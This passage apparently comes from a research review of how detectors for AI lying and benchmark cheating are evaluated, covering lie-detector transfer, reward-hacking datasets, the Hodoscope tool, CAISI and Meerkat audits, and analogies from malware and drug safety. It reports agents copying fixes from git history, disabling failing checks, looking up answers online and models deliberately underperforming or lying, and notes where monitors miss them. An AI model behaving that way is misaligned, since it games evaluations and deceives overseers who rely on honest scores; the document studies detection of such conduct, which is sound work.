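Some detectors also worked in settings they were not trained on. Those trained on one form of sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user against its own belief, worked reasonably well on other forms. Training on denials of an ability involving ASCII text helped detect deliberate underperformance at chess, where the model also understates its ability. But training on factual lies did not help with role-play, and detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never detected deliberate underperformance.

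Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did. A detector can do well on sycophancy by recognising agreement, and on underperformance by recognising denials of ability, without learning anything the two kinds of lie have in common. The researchers report no separate measure of similarity, so this explanation fits the results but still needs to be tested separately.

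They also consider why a general sign of lying might be missing. A model that follows the star may have no access to the reason for its choice, in which case its explanation is a guess rather than an attempt to conceal that reason. Other labelled lies may be reflexes, or sincere statements by a model whose beliefs change with its role, as Smith and colleagues had warned. Each case is labelled a lie, but the model's internal state may have little in common with its state during other lies.

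The transfer from ASCII text to chess also shows that how settings are sorted can affect the result. Both settings involve a false claim of inability, so if one is in the training half and the other in the test half, the test withholds a setting but not really a type. Keeping related settings in the same half would make the test harder.

### How label errors affect the result

The first set of labels was unreliable. For sycophancy, the researchers had counted any change of answer towards the user's view as a lie, although a hint can also change an answer at random. They then had GPT-5 review the candidates with full background information, which changed about a quarter of the labels, and 46% of those in one sycophancy setting. A researcher checked GPT-5's labels on about ten examples per category and agreed with all of them for sycophancy, 80% for factual lies and 60% for examples involving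 games.

Label errors limit how well any detector can score. On a balanced test set where a share *e* of labels is wrong at random, a perfect detector ranks a pair correctly if both labels are right, incorrectly if both are wrong, and correctly half the time if one is wrong. Its AUROC is therefore

(1 − *e*)² + *e* × (1 − *e*) = 1 − *e*.

The review changed a quarter of the labels, but this does not mean that a quarter of the final labels are wrong. If they were, even a perfect detector would score only 0.75, about what the trained detectors scored on withheld types. The score of 0.95 on trained types suggests that at most about 5% of those labels are wrong at random, so random errors could explain the gap only if they were much more common in the withheld types. Systematic errors are harder to rule out, because a detector can learn them from the training half and then fail on a half with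 different errors.

### Large models that received no training

Hopkins and colleagues also tried asking models directly about lying. Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the wording, while the much larger Qwen3-235B had 0.98 to 0.99. Models generally did better when asked whether the AI in a conversation had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. The researchers suggest that the third-person question may free a model from a role it was playing.

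A contest called Aletheia's Quest provides similar evidence. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), it ranked lie detectors on ten held-out datasets. In the track that allowed access to the suspect model's internals, the winning entry scored the model's own judgement of its conversation.

These results make large models with a simple prompt a serious alternative to trained detectors, but they may overstate performance on unknown types. Another large language model labeled which examples were lies, so a detector that judges conversations in a similar way has an advantage. Some conversations also contain obvious clues, such as an instruction to lie or the threat to delete the chess player. Some of the prompts defined lying in detail, and one listed sycophancy and deliberate underperformance by name, so a detector using that prompt was instructed to look for those types even though it had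 not been trained on them.

### Liars' Bench and the limits of probes

Hopkins and colleagues tested detectors that read conversations. Probes, which read a model's internal activations, have had similar trouble with Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies and honest answers. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes the benchmark as covering seven settings and four open-weight models. In one setting, a model hides what it knows about a user's gender, and in another, it denies knowing how to do something dangerous.

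In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on other lies and tested them on four of these settings. A standard probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 when the model pretended, for instance, to be human. It scored 0.13 on denials of dangerous knowledge, which is far worse than guessing, because it rated the honest answer as more deceptive in 87% of pairs.

The model's activations still contained the information needed to detect these denials. Moustafa and colleagues asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, supplied the answer "No", and trained probes on the activations. A probe trained on other lies scored 0.12 on the denials, while one trained on half of the denials scored 0.95 on the other half.

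More training data does not necessarily help a probe detect types of lies it was not trained on. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, probes trained on instructed lies kept improving on that type as the number of training conversations rose from 100 to 3,000. On other types, the probes that read activations stopped improving at about 560 conversations and then got slightly worse on average, probably because the extra data taught them more about how instructed lies look.

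The distance between types can also depend on how developers train the model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any of five kinds of truth and falsehood worked on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies. Probes transferred to and from sycophancy substantially better in base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chat assistants.

Yoo and Skapars (2026) report some progress in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They divided a small model's activations into components, had a language model pick those that seemed to represent deception in general, and trained a probe on only those components. This closed 78% of the gap to a probe trained on the test data for one withheld dataset, about insider trading, and 25% for another, about deliberate underperformance. Poor transfer may therefore result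 partly from how researchers train probes, but the difference between the two results shows that transfer still depends heavily on the type of deception.

### Withholding the source of the logs

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. They converted 11 public datasets to a common format and ran tests on six. MALT and TRACE contain long logs of agents using tools. School of Reward Hacks, Countdown-Code, Jozdien and Matonski contain shorter tasks.

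They trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on five of the six sources and tested it on the sixth, then repeated this for each source. The table gives AUROC on the withheld source before and after training.

| Withheld source | Test cases | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jozdien | 1,605 | 0.745 | 0.984 | +0.239 |
| MALT | 419 | 0.881 | 0.937 | +0.056 |
| Countdown-Code | 334 | 0.969 | 0.999 | +0.030 |
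| TRACE | 517 | 0.716 | 0.742 | +0.026 |
| Matonski | 100 | 0.977 | 0.982 | +0.005 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 2,046 | 0.869 | 0.729 | −0.140 |

Training on other sources helped on five of the six sources, and the average rose from 0.859 to 0.895. Without Jozdien, however, the average change over the other five is slightly negative. The gains on TRACE and Matonski are no larger than the variation between repeated training runs. A developer who trained a detector this way could not have predicted whether it would improve or get worse on the next source.

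Withholding a source also withholds a type when no other source contains it. Countdown-Code consists of arithmetic puzzles in which a model can cheat by removing a check from the program that verifies its answer. In the tests, it was the only source of cases that Quan and colleagues classed as tampering with the reward. The detector scored 0.999 on these cases without training on any of them. This score is less impressive because the untrained model already reached 0.969, and because some of the cheating in MALT and TRACE involves altering tests, which is closely related.

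Quan and colleagues also divided all six sources at random, keeping identical prompts together, and the trained model had an AUROC of 0.997 on the cases they held back. This is much higher than the average of 0.895, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the 0.997 pools all the sources. A random split is easier because it lets a detector benefit from recurring task templates, formatting and labelling habits that a new source may not share.

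Changing the format had an even larger effect. A model trained on multiple-choice questions about reward hacking scored 0.999 on other such questions but 0.492, no better than guessing, on the written answers and logs.

### What a pooled score hides

Quan and colleagues also tested six larger models without training them. The best, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC of 0.962 across all cases. Its accuracy was 96.1% on the four sources of shorter tasks but 80.2% on the agent logs from MALT and TRACE, a drop of 15.9 percentage points. For the four strongest models tested on every source, the drop ranged from 10.7 to 15.9 points. Most of the extra errors were misses, since recall was 25 to 28 points lower on the agent logs.

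The agent logs are also longer, cover a different mixture of cheating and have labels from different procedures, so the researchers do not claim that they are harder simply because they record agents. One weaker model, GPT-5 Nano, was more accurate on them. Still, a developer who wants to monitor agents would learn more from the 80.2% than from the pooled score.

A pooled AUROC can hide such a weakness because it compares every violation with every harmless case, whatever their sources. Agent logs from MALT and TRACE made up about 18% of the violations and 19% of the harmless cases, so only about 3.5% of the comparisons (0.18 × 0.19) were between two agent logs, even though a monitor of agents has to tell cheating agents from honest ones. Most of the other comparisons were between two shorter tasks, which were easier for the best models.

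Comparisons between sources can also make a detector look worse than it is. If the detector gives higher scores to everything from one source, harmless cases from that source will outrank violations from another. GPT-5 Nano had a pooled AUROC of 0.817, but its average over the separate sources was 0.857. Reporting each source separately avoids the problem in either case.

Pooling types of failure causes the same problem. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for lie detectors on a smaller and a larger Llama model. Most of the lies followed an instruction to deceive. Only 9% of the smaller model's lies and 4% of the larger model's were spontaneous. A detector that recognised every instructed lie and guessed on the rest would score about the same, at roughly 0.95 and 0.98. At the threshold in use, the detectors flagged only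 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. The pooled scores hardly reflect performance on spontaneous lies, which matter most for safety.

### Splitting malware by date

Researchers who study malware, software written to do harm, have long dealt with failures that change over time. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and new families keep appearing. In ten-fold cross-validation, researchers divide their samples at random into ten parts and test on each part after training on the other nine. Almost every family in the test part then also has members in the training data, including families that did not exist when the older samples appeared.

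Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much malware detectors' scores fall when the test apps are newer than the training apps. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and tested two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid. With random folds, which ignore dates, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.91. When they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next two years, its score fell to 0.58. MaMaDroid's score fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

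Drebin scored 0.76 and MaMaDroid 0.49 on malware older than their training data, better than either did on future malware. This is probably because a detector that has seen one version of a malware family can recognise earlier versions, an advantage it doesn't have with malware that has yet to appear.

The paper proposes three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training sample must be older than every test sample.
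2. Malware and harmless apps in the same test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can succeed by recognising old apps, for example from the Android functions they use.
3. The share of malware in the test must match its share in real use, which the researchers put at about 10% for Android.

Breaking the third rule can hide the effect of time completely. When malware made up 90% of both the training and the test data, Drebin scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96 on later apps. A detector that flagged every app in such a test would have 90% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of about 0.95.

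Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) found a similar fall in an extended study, also titled *TESSERACT*, of 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. Drebin's score fell from 0.85 to 0.47 when a split by date replaced the random folds. The score for DeepDrebin, which uses deep learning on the same features, fell from 0.84 to 0.36.

A decline on a split by date could come from new malware families, changes within old ones, or both. To separate these causes, *AndroTruth* (2025) splits malware by year but keeps the same families in training and testing. Models that assign malware to families still did far worse than they did with random folds, so changes within known families account for at least part of the decline.

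The rate of decline also varies. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 score of a detector called EMBER fell only from 0.948 on samples from mid-2023 to 0.905 on samples from the second half of 2024. A developer therefore has to measure the rate of decline instead of assuming that one from another detector or period applies.

### Established and emerging side effects

Drug safety researchers face a similar problem when they look for side effects that clinical trials missed. They search health records and reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers for drugs and medical events that occur together more often than expected. To test a search method, they need a reference set that includes both pairs in which the drug is known to cause the event and pairs in which it very probably does not.

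Two large projects, OMOP and EU-ADR, built their reference sets mainly from established side effects. Norén, Caster and colleagues (2014) argued in *Zoo or Savannah?* that researchers should instead test their methods on emerging side effects. The title compares established effects to animals in a zoo, where anyone can spot them, and emerging ones to animals in the wild.

Public knowledge of a side effect can change the data. Once a warning appears, doctors may report the effect more often, which makes it easier for a search method to find, but they may also stop prescribing the drug to patients at risk, which makes it harder. A method may therefore perform differently on a well-known effect than it would have before the warning, when detection would have been most useful.

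Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014), in *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, built a set to avoid this problem. They started from 975 safety-related changes to drug labels that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2013. They read the labels, including earlier versions, and applied ten rules to exclude changes that were not really new or that common search methods could not test, which left 91. After merging different names for the same drug or event, they had 62 drug-event pairs, each with the month in which the new effect entered the label. One pair, from July 2013, links the blood pressure drug olmesartan to a severe intestinal disorder.

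The comparison set has 75 harmless pairs, made by randomly combining the same drugs and events and checking that the label did not mention the combination. Each drug and event appears about equally often in both groups, so a method cannot succeed just by flagging drugs with many side effects or events that many drugs cause.

Researchers can run a search method on only the data available before each label change, then measure how many of the 62 effects in this set the method would have flagged and how early. To keep the test fair, Harpaz and colleagues did not use medical literature or patient reports to confirm the pairs, because researchers might later test methods on those same sources. This leaves each pair less certain, since the FDA can add an effect to a label without definitive proof that the drug causes it.

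The set is small, but if a method flagged all 62 effects and the drug-event pairs were independent, the lower 95% confidence bound on its recall would be about 95%. Many pairs share a drug or an event, so the real bound would be lower. Few recent discoveries are suitable for such a test, as the fall from 975 label changes to 91 shows.

Later work has not settled which search methods are best. The 2022 review *Methods for drug safety signal detection* found that no method did best in all studies or for all drugs and outcomes, and that studies measured and reported performance differently. Lee, Lee and colleagues combined well-known reference sets into a larger one in *A Data-Driven Reference Standard for Adverse Drug Reaction (RS-ADR) Signal Assessment* (2022). A larger set reduces the effect of chance, but merging sets of recognised effects does not answer Norén and colleagues' objection.

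### Leakage into the training data

A held-out test fails if information about the withheld cases reaches the detector, most simply through duplicates. Several datasets in RH-Detect use the same prompt for both a cheating answer and an honest one, so a random split can put one prompt on both sides. Quan and colleagues computed a fingerprint from each prompt's text and kept all cases with the same fingerprint on one side. This catches exact copies but not paraphrases, which they acknowledge may remain. Malware families pose the same problem, since two members can share most of their code without being identical.

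Language models are another source of leakage because they are trained on much of the public internet. A researcher can withhold a case from a detector's own training but not from the earlier training of the language model inside it. *Moirae* (2026) compares a system of language-model agents with conventional malware detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016. One of those detectors fell from 92% accuracy on apps from 2017 to 62% on apps from 2021, while the agents stayed between about 87% and 92%. The test apps were all newer than the conventional detectors' training data, but the language models probably learned from text written after those apps appeared, possibly including descriptions of the malware. The agents may really be as reliable on new malware, but showing this would require testing them on malware that appeared after the models were trained.

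Leakage can also be hard to separate from difficulty. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that a filter for harmful requests was 91.0% accurate on public prompts and 33.8% accurate on newly written ones. But many of the new prompts also disguised their purpose as business or research, so the two sets differed in difficulty as well as novelty. A fairer comparison would match the old and new prompts for how openly they state their purpose.

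### Withheld types were already known to somebody

Researchers can only withhold a type of failure that somebody has already noticed and labelled. Before anyone reported agents copying fixes from a project's stored history, for example, no split of the existing cases could have tested a detector on that failure. Withholding cases prevents a detector from learning them directly, but it does not make them representative of failures that nobody has noticed, so a good score on withheld types can still overstate recall in the field.

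The number of types is also small. Hopkins and colleagues had many thousands of lies but only 12 settings, so they withheld about six at a time. As with known-case recall, a poor score is more informative than a good one, since a detector may score well because the withheld types happen to resemble those it was trained on.

Splits by date have the same limit, because the labels depend on what people eventually recognised. Both *TESSERACT* studies label an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flag it, and as harmless if none does. Malware that every antivirus program missed is therefore labelled harmless, and correctly flagging it would count as a false positive.

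## Searching agent records and software for new violations

To test whether a detector can find unnoticed failures, researchers have to run it on unlabelled material. The detector flags cases, people decide which are real violations, and the researchers check whether the confirmed ones had already been reported.

Unlike a replay or a held-out test, searching agent records and software for new violations can find failures that nobody knew about, but it doesn't show how many were missed. It also needs a lot of human checking. According to *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark built on Android apps, AI agents now report software vulnerabilities faster than maintainers can review them.

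### How Hodoscope chooses what people read

Hodoscope, the tool Zhong and colleagues used to find the flaw in Commit0, suggests which actions a person should read first, but does not decide whether an agent cheated. It relies on the assumption that cheating is usually more common in some groups of logs than in others. The groups may be different models on one benchmark, or one model on different sets of tasks. If only one model has discovered a trick, its logs will contain a cluster of actions that the others lack, even if no one has described the trick before.

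The tool works in four steps:

1. It splits each log into single actions, such as one command and its output. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason, leaving out the names of files and libraries. A command that prints part of a file in the Django project becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file".
2. A second model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that is similar for summaries with similar meanings. The tool then arranges the embeddings on a flat map, with similar actions close together.
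3. For each group, it estimates how densely the group's actions fill each part of the map, and subtracts the average density of the other groups. The result is positive where the group does something more often than the others do.
4. It ranks the group's actions for review. The first is the one with the largest difference in density. Each later choice combines a large difference with a large distance from the actions already chosen, so that the reviewer does not read the same trick 20 times.

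The reviewer can follow this ranking or explore the map, clicking on points to read the original commands. Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss violations and flag harmless behavior. If every group cheats in the same way and equally often, the densities cancel out. If only one or two runs contain a trick, the few points may not form a visible cluster. An unusual cluster may also be harmless, for instance when one model tends to debug in a different way.

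### The flaw in Commit0

Zhong and colleagues compared the logs of 15 models on Commit0 and noticed a cluster of commands, concentrated in MiniMax-M2.5's logs, that read the project's stored history. They opened some of these actions and found the agent looking for the original code and copying it. The review took less than ten minutes.

The logs came from OpenHands, an organisation that ranks coding models. It removed the old history from the benchmark and retested the models. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) gives the scores and running times.

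| Model | Score before | Score after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

Removing the history was a good test of the finding because models that relied on copying should then have scored lower. All ten scores are multiples of one sixteenth, allowing for rounding, which suggests that the benchmark had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from solving eight tasks to solving three without the history, and it took nearly four times as long, which is strong evidence that it had been copying.

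The evidence is weaker for the other four models, each of which lost two tasks. Chance may explain part of these drops, because an agent's results vary from run to run and the table covers only the models that Zhong and colleagues count as affected. DeepSeek's model also became faster after the fix, although losing a shortcut should have slowed it down. Reading these models' logs would better establish how much they copied.

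The flaw Hodoscope found in Commit0 was new for that benchmark, but a SWE-bench user had reported the same loophole in September 2025. In December 2025, CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* listed removing git histories as one way to stop agents from finding solutions. A text search for `git log` would have found the commands in the Commit0 logs, and Zhong and colleagues later used a similar search to count them. Hodoscope drew attention to the commands before anyone had thought to search for them. The discovery therefore shows that the tool can find a new instance of a known type of violation, but not that it can find a new type.

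### How much reading the tool saves

Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read, in the suggested order, before reaching the first confirmed violation. Besides Commit0, they used two benchmarks with already reported exploits. On ImpossibleBench, they compared GPT-5's actions on impossible tasks with those on the original versions. On SWE-bench, they compared iQuest-Coder-V1 with four other models, because iQuest's first evaluation had left later fixes in the stored history.

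The table gives the average position of the first violation over ten repetitions, each on a random half of the actions.

| Review order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Share of actions that were violations | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |

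The results for random review are close to what the base rates predict. On Commit0, about one in six of MiniMax-M2.5's actions exploited the history, so a reader picking actions at random would have to read about six to find one. The flaw probably went unnoticed because nobody had read those logs closely, not because it was hard to see. Hodoscope reduced reading the most on ImpossibleBench, by about 23-fold, because violations there were rare.

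The comparison between groups is the tool's central idea, but it made a clear difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, ranking only by the density of the group's own actions did about as well. Even on ImpossibleBench, the size of the benefit is uncertain, because the average of 62 without the comparison had a standard deviation of 72. Replacing the pipeline's language models with weaker ones from 2024 hardly changed the results, which suggests that the method does not need the best models.

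These positions leave out some of the reviewer's work. They refer only to actions within the group that cheated, such as those of MiniMax-M2.5. A reviewer who did not know which of the 15 models to suspect might have to read the first few suggestions for each. The measure also stops at the first violation. On ImpossibleBench, an average of only 1.2 of the first 20 suggestions were confirmed violations, compared with 0.2 in a random order.

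Fixed rules determined which actions counted as violations, and some rules were stricter than others. For ImpossibleBench, only edits to test files counted, so any other kinds of cheating among the suggestions would have been missed. For SWE-bench, any use of `git log` or `git show` counted, whether or not the agent found the fix. CAISI found Claude Opus 4 looking at later changes on SWE-bench Verified, but never at the fix for the bug it was working on. The 132 actions counted under the SWE-bench rule may therefore not all be cases of copying.

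Zhong and colleagues chose not to measure precision or recall because the tool produces candidates for people to judge. If the first violation is near the top of the list, reviewers would find one trick quickly, but the same logs may contain a second trick that formed no cluster.

### Whether the rediscoveries were blind

Zhong and colleagues say they rediscovered the SWE-bench exploit under blind conditions, but they do not define "blind". The tool was blind in that its instructions did not describe any way of cheating. The researchers refined the summarising prompt using 19 actions from ImpossibleBench, none of which involved cheating. They adjusted nothing for Commit0 or SWE-bench, so the results on those two benchmarks are better evidence that the method works on unfamiliar logs.

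The researchers did the reviewing themselves, so they were not blind in the same way. Zhong is also first author of ImpossibleBench and already knew how agents cheat on it. A reviewer who has heard of the git-history exploit will immediately recognise it in a cluster of `git log` commands that others may take for ordinary debugging.

Claude Opus 4.6 made that mistake when the researchers showed it one such command without the issue report. The test used one action and one judge, so it shows that a capable model can overlook the trick but not how often this happens. It also doesn't show whether a person who didn't know about the exploit would have done better. Researchers could test this by giving Hodoscope's maps to reviewers who had never heard of the exploits, and including maps of logs that contain no cheating.

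### Adding confirmed cases to a judge's prompt

Once people have confirmed a trick, they can describe it in a log judge's prompt to help the judge detect it in future. Zhong and colleagues picked six cheating actions from Hodoscope's clusters on ImpossibleBench and added them, with comments, to a prompt that already instructed the judge to look for cheating. They tested four judges on ImpossibleBench with and without these examples.

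| Judge | AUROC without examples | AUROC with examples | Recall without examples | Recall with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

Recall is measured here at a false positive rate of 5%. The examples improved GPT-4.1's recall. They also raised GPT-4o-mini's AUROC, but it still caught none of the cheating at this threshold. With the examples, the strongest judge missed 42% of the cheating, up from 14%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have made it focus on particular tricks at the expense of its own broader reasoning.

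If that explanation is right, writing known failures into a judge's instructions could make the judge worse at recognising unknown ones. The experiment does not test this directly, because the examples came from the same benchmark as the test cases. It also used only one set of six examples, and another set might have had a different effect.

### CAISI's search of its own logs

CAISI's reviewing models performed best when the rubric included concrete examples of what to flag and what not to flag, though CAISI gives no figures for the improvement. All six examples in the ImpossibleBench experiment were cases of cheating, which may partly explain why examples worked less well there.

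CAISI wrote the rubric while searching the logs. At first it set the reviewing models to flag too many logs, because staff could remove false alarms later but could not recover a kind of behaviour that the models never flagged. Staff read the flagged logs, refined the rubric and saved their own verdicts for later checks. When the reviewing models gave different verdicts on a log, staff took this as a sign that a rule might be unclear.

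One early instruction was to flag any successful solution that differed from the intended one. This is a promising way to find new types of cheating because it requires a description of the intended solution but not of the trick. But it also flags honest solutions that the benchmark's designers did not think of. The finished rubric's "other" category is less promising, because a model can use it only if it already recognises the unlisted behaviour as cheating. CAISI does not report a separate count of the cases its reviewers put in this category, so the published results do not show how well it works.

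Staff checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent must find a secret string, GPT-5 found the answer online in three runs and o3 did so in one. On the 498 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five by writing code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug. In one case, the agent disabled a built-in check that was failing because of the bug. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o streamed random data to a server until the server stopped responding, instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability.

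Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench string at least once, and none succeeded. An audit that counts attempts will therefore report far more cheating than one that counts only successes.

Most of this behaviour was of a known type. Other evaluators had described agents that looked up benchmark answers or wrote code to suit the tests, and the makers of CVE-Bench had recently closed several of its loopholes. The audit mainly added new instances and a rough idea of how common they were. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed some cases.

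CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a later joint paper with the UK AI Security Institute and others that recommends designing and validating such tools iteratively. This is a sensible way to find cheating, but logs used to develop the rubric can no longer test it independently.

### Meerkat's higher count on Cybench

Meerkat is a 2026 system for finding violations in large collections of agent logs. Its developers first tested it on labelled logs, then applied it to 464 successful Cybench runs and found cheating in 16, about four times as much as earlier estimates.

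CAISI's four cases fit that ratio, but the comparison measures the tools' quality only if both searched the same runs. CAISI searched logs from its own past evaluations, where only GPT-5 and o3 solved Cybench challenges by finding answers online. A collection with more runs by similar models would probably contain more cheating for any tool to find. Internet access also matters because an offline agent cannot look up a published solution.

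The percentages also have different denominators. Sixteen out of 464 is 3.4% of successful runs, while the 0.3% that Hamin and Edelman report for Cybench is a share of all logs, including failures. At that rate, four cases correspond to about 1,300 logs. If a third of those runs had succeeded, the same four cases would be 0.9% of the successes. To compare the tools fairly, researchers would have to run both on the same logs and have people check everything either one flagged.

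Meerkat's developers also reported cheating on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The benchmark's maintainers confirmed several cases in their *leaderboard integrity update*. The agent ForgeCode starts each task by writing a file of notes for itself, and in several runs it downloaded the solution and put it in that file. The maintainers set the scores for those runs to zero. They credit the benchmark's community with identifying the problems and do not mention any tool, so their update does not show that Meerkat found the violations first.

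Some of the other cases in the statement would be hard to detect from an agent's log. One developer had stored encrypted solutions inside the agent's program. Another had uploaded the test folder along with the agent, which the developer said was an accident. If the log shows only an agent working quickly towards a correct answer, a tool that examines actions may find nothing unusual.

Terminal-Bench now plans to run an automated judge on every successful run and let developers challenge its decisions. These challenges should correct some false positives but are unlikely to reveal misses, because a developer whose agent cheated undetected has no reason to challenge the decision.

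### Known-bug scores beside new discoveries

Software vulnerabilities are often easier to confirm than cheating because a crash can show that one exists. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) relied on this both to test AI agents on known vulnerabilities and to look for new ones.

Their benchmark contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 projects, all found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. The agent receives the code from before the fix and a description of the vulnerability, including its approximate location and cause. It must write an input that triggers the vulnerability. The researchers compile the program with sanitizers, which are checks that crash it when it misuses memory. An input succeeds if it crashes the old version but not the fixed one.

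GPT-5 had the best result, scoring 22.0% with extended reasoning and 7.7% without it. Both scores measure how well it reproduced vulnerabilities that had already been described, not how well it found them.

The same agents found vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. Some inputs meant to trigger a known vulnerability also crashed the fixed program, or even its latest version. From these, Wang and colleagues identified ten new vulnerabilities and 17 incomplete fixes. They then ran agents on 431 projects without describing any vulnerability to them and found 25 more. By the time they published these figures, developers had fixed ten of the new vulnerabilities.

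The benchmark scores such discoveries as failures, because an input that crashes the fixed version does not count as a success. An agent that strays from its target may therefore find more new vulnerabilities but get a lower score. *SWE-Test* (2026) objects more generally that recall on a fixed list is a biased measure, because nobody can list all the vulnerabilities in a program, and that CyberGym gives credit only for the one disclosed target.

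*SWE-Test* avoids the problem by testing whether an agent can reach a program's branches, the points where the program can take one path or another. Researchers can list every branch, so the total is known. In some tests, the agent has to write an input that reaches a particular branch. In another, it has 12 hours to reach as many as it can. These tests do not measure detection directly, since an agent can reach faulty code without noticing the fault.

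Crashes also reveal only some vulnerabilities. CyberGym covers only memory errors and similar faults that sanitizers can recognise, mostly in C and C++ programs. An app that showed one user's private messages to another would not crash. *MobileCybench* instead tests security properties, using 495 small programs called probes across 13 Android apps. A probe might check whether an attacker has read a file that should be private. It checks this regardless of how the attacker got in, so it can detect a vulnerability that was unknown when the researchers wrote the probe.

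Five coding agents triggered the probes at an average rate of 28.8% when they had only the compiled app, and 32.8% when they also had the source code. Building and running the benchmark uncovered 23 unreported vulnerabilities, most of which maintainers have confirmed. That count includes vulnerabilities found while building the benchmark, so the people writing the probes may have noticed some of them before any agent did. The probes cover only properties that somebody thought to write down.

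### How claims of new vulnerabilities hold up

Fuzzing researchers have long supported their work with lists of new vulnerabilities, so their field is a useful guide to how reliable such lists are. *Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (Schloegel, Bars et al., 2024) found 289 fuzzing papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2023 and examined a random 150 in detail.

Researchers looking for vulnerabilities in real software have requested and received CVE numbers of questionable quality. A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and papers often present these numbers as proof of a tool's worth. Because researchers can request the numbers themselves, a number does not prove that the bug threatens anyone's security or that the program's maintainers consider it a vulnerability. Confirmation by the maintainers is better evidence, but it requires someone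 with the time to examine the report properly.

Finding a serious new vulnerability doesn't necessarily mean that a new fuzzer is better than existing ones. The 150 papers tested fuzzers on 753 different programs, 76% of which appeared in only one paper. If nobody has fuzzed a program before, an old fuzzer might find the same bugs in it. To show that an existing fuzzer would have missed them, researchers have to run one on the same program for the same length of time.

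Researchers who compare fuzzers also have to repeat the comparison, because fuzzers generate inputs partly at random. Influential guidelines from 2018 called for enough repetitions to rule out luck, and the experiments published with them used 30. Schloegel and colleagues found that later researchers took this to mean anything from three to 20 repetitions, and that many skipped the statistical tests.

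Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce claims from eight papers but could not fully support them. They chose the eight as case studies, so the result can't be read as a failure rate for the whole field. Independent checks were uncommon. Two of the conferences offered to have reviewers reproduce a paper's results, and only 16 of the 57 eligible papers passed.

### Why a count of new finds is not a rate

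A confirmed new violation proves that a detector can find something unreported, but not what share of violations it would find. Counts of new finds are not a safe way to rank detectors either, because they depend on effort. Suppose a detector has a chance *p* of finding a particular violation in one run, and runs are independent. Its chance of finding the violation at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

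If a program has 100 violations and a detector has a 1% chance of finding each one per run, it will find about 63 of them in 100 runs. A detector with a 5% chance per run will find about 40 in ten runs. The first detector finds more only because it ran ten times as often. A useful report therefore states the number of runs, their cost, and the time people spent reviewing the results. Zhong and colleagues give the cost of processing one set of logs and their approximate review time. Wang and colleagues report spending over $40,000 on model fees, but that sum covers their whole evaluation, including the tests on known vulnerabilities.

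The choice of what to count can change the result just as much. The Commit0 discovery could be counted as 163 actions by MiniMax-M2.5, five models with inflated scores, or one flaw in a benchmark. All three counts are correct, but only the last measures how many separate flaws a tool has found.

Software has the same problem, since one bug can crash a program in many ways. Fuzzing researchers often group crashes by the functions that were running at the time, a method called stack hashing. This can count one bug as several, or several as one, and the 2018 guidelines advise against relying on it. *CyberGym* reports ten new vulnerabilities from one search and 25 from the other, but a total of 34, perhaps because both searches found the same one.

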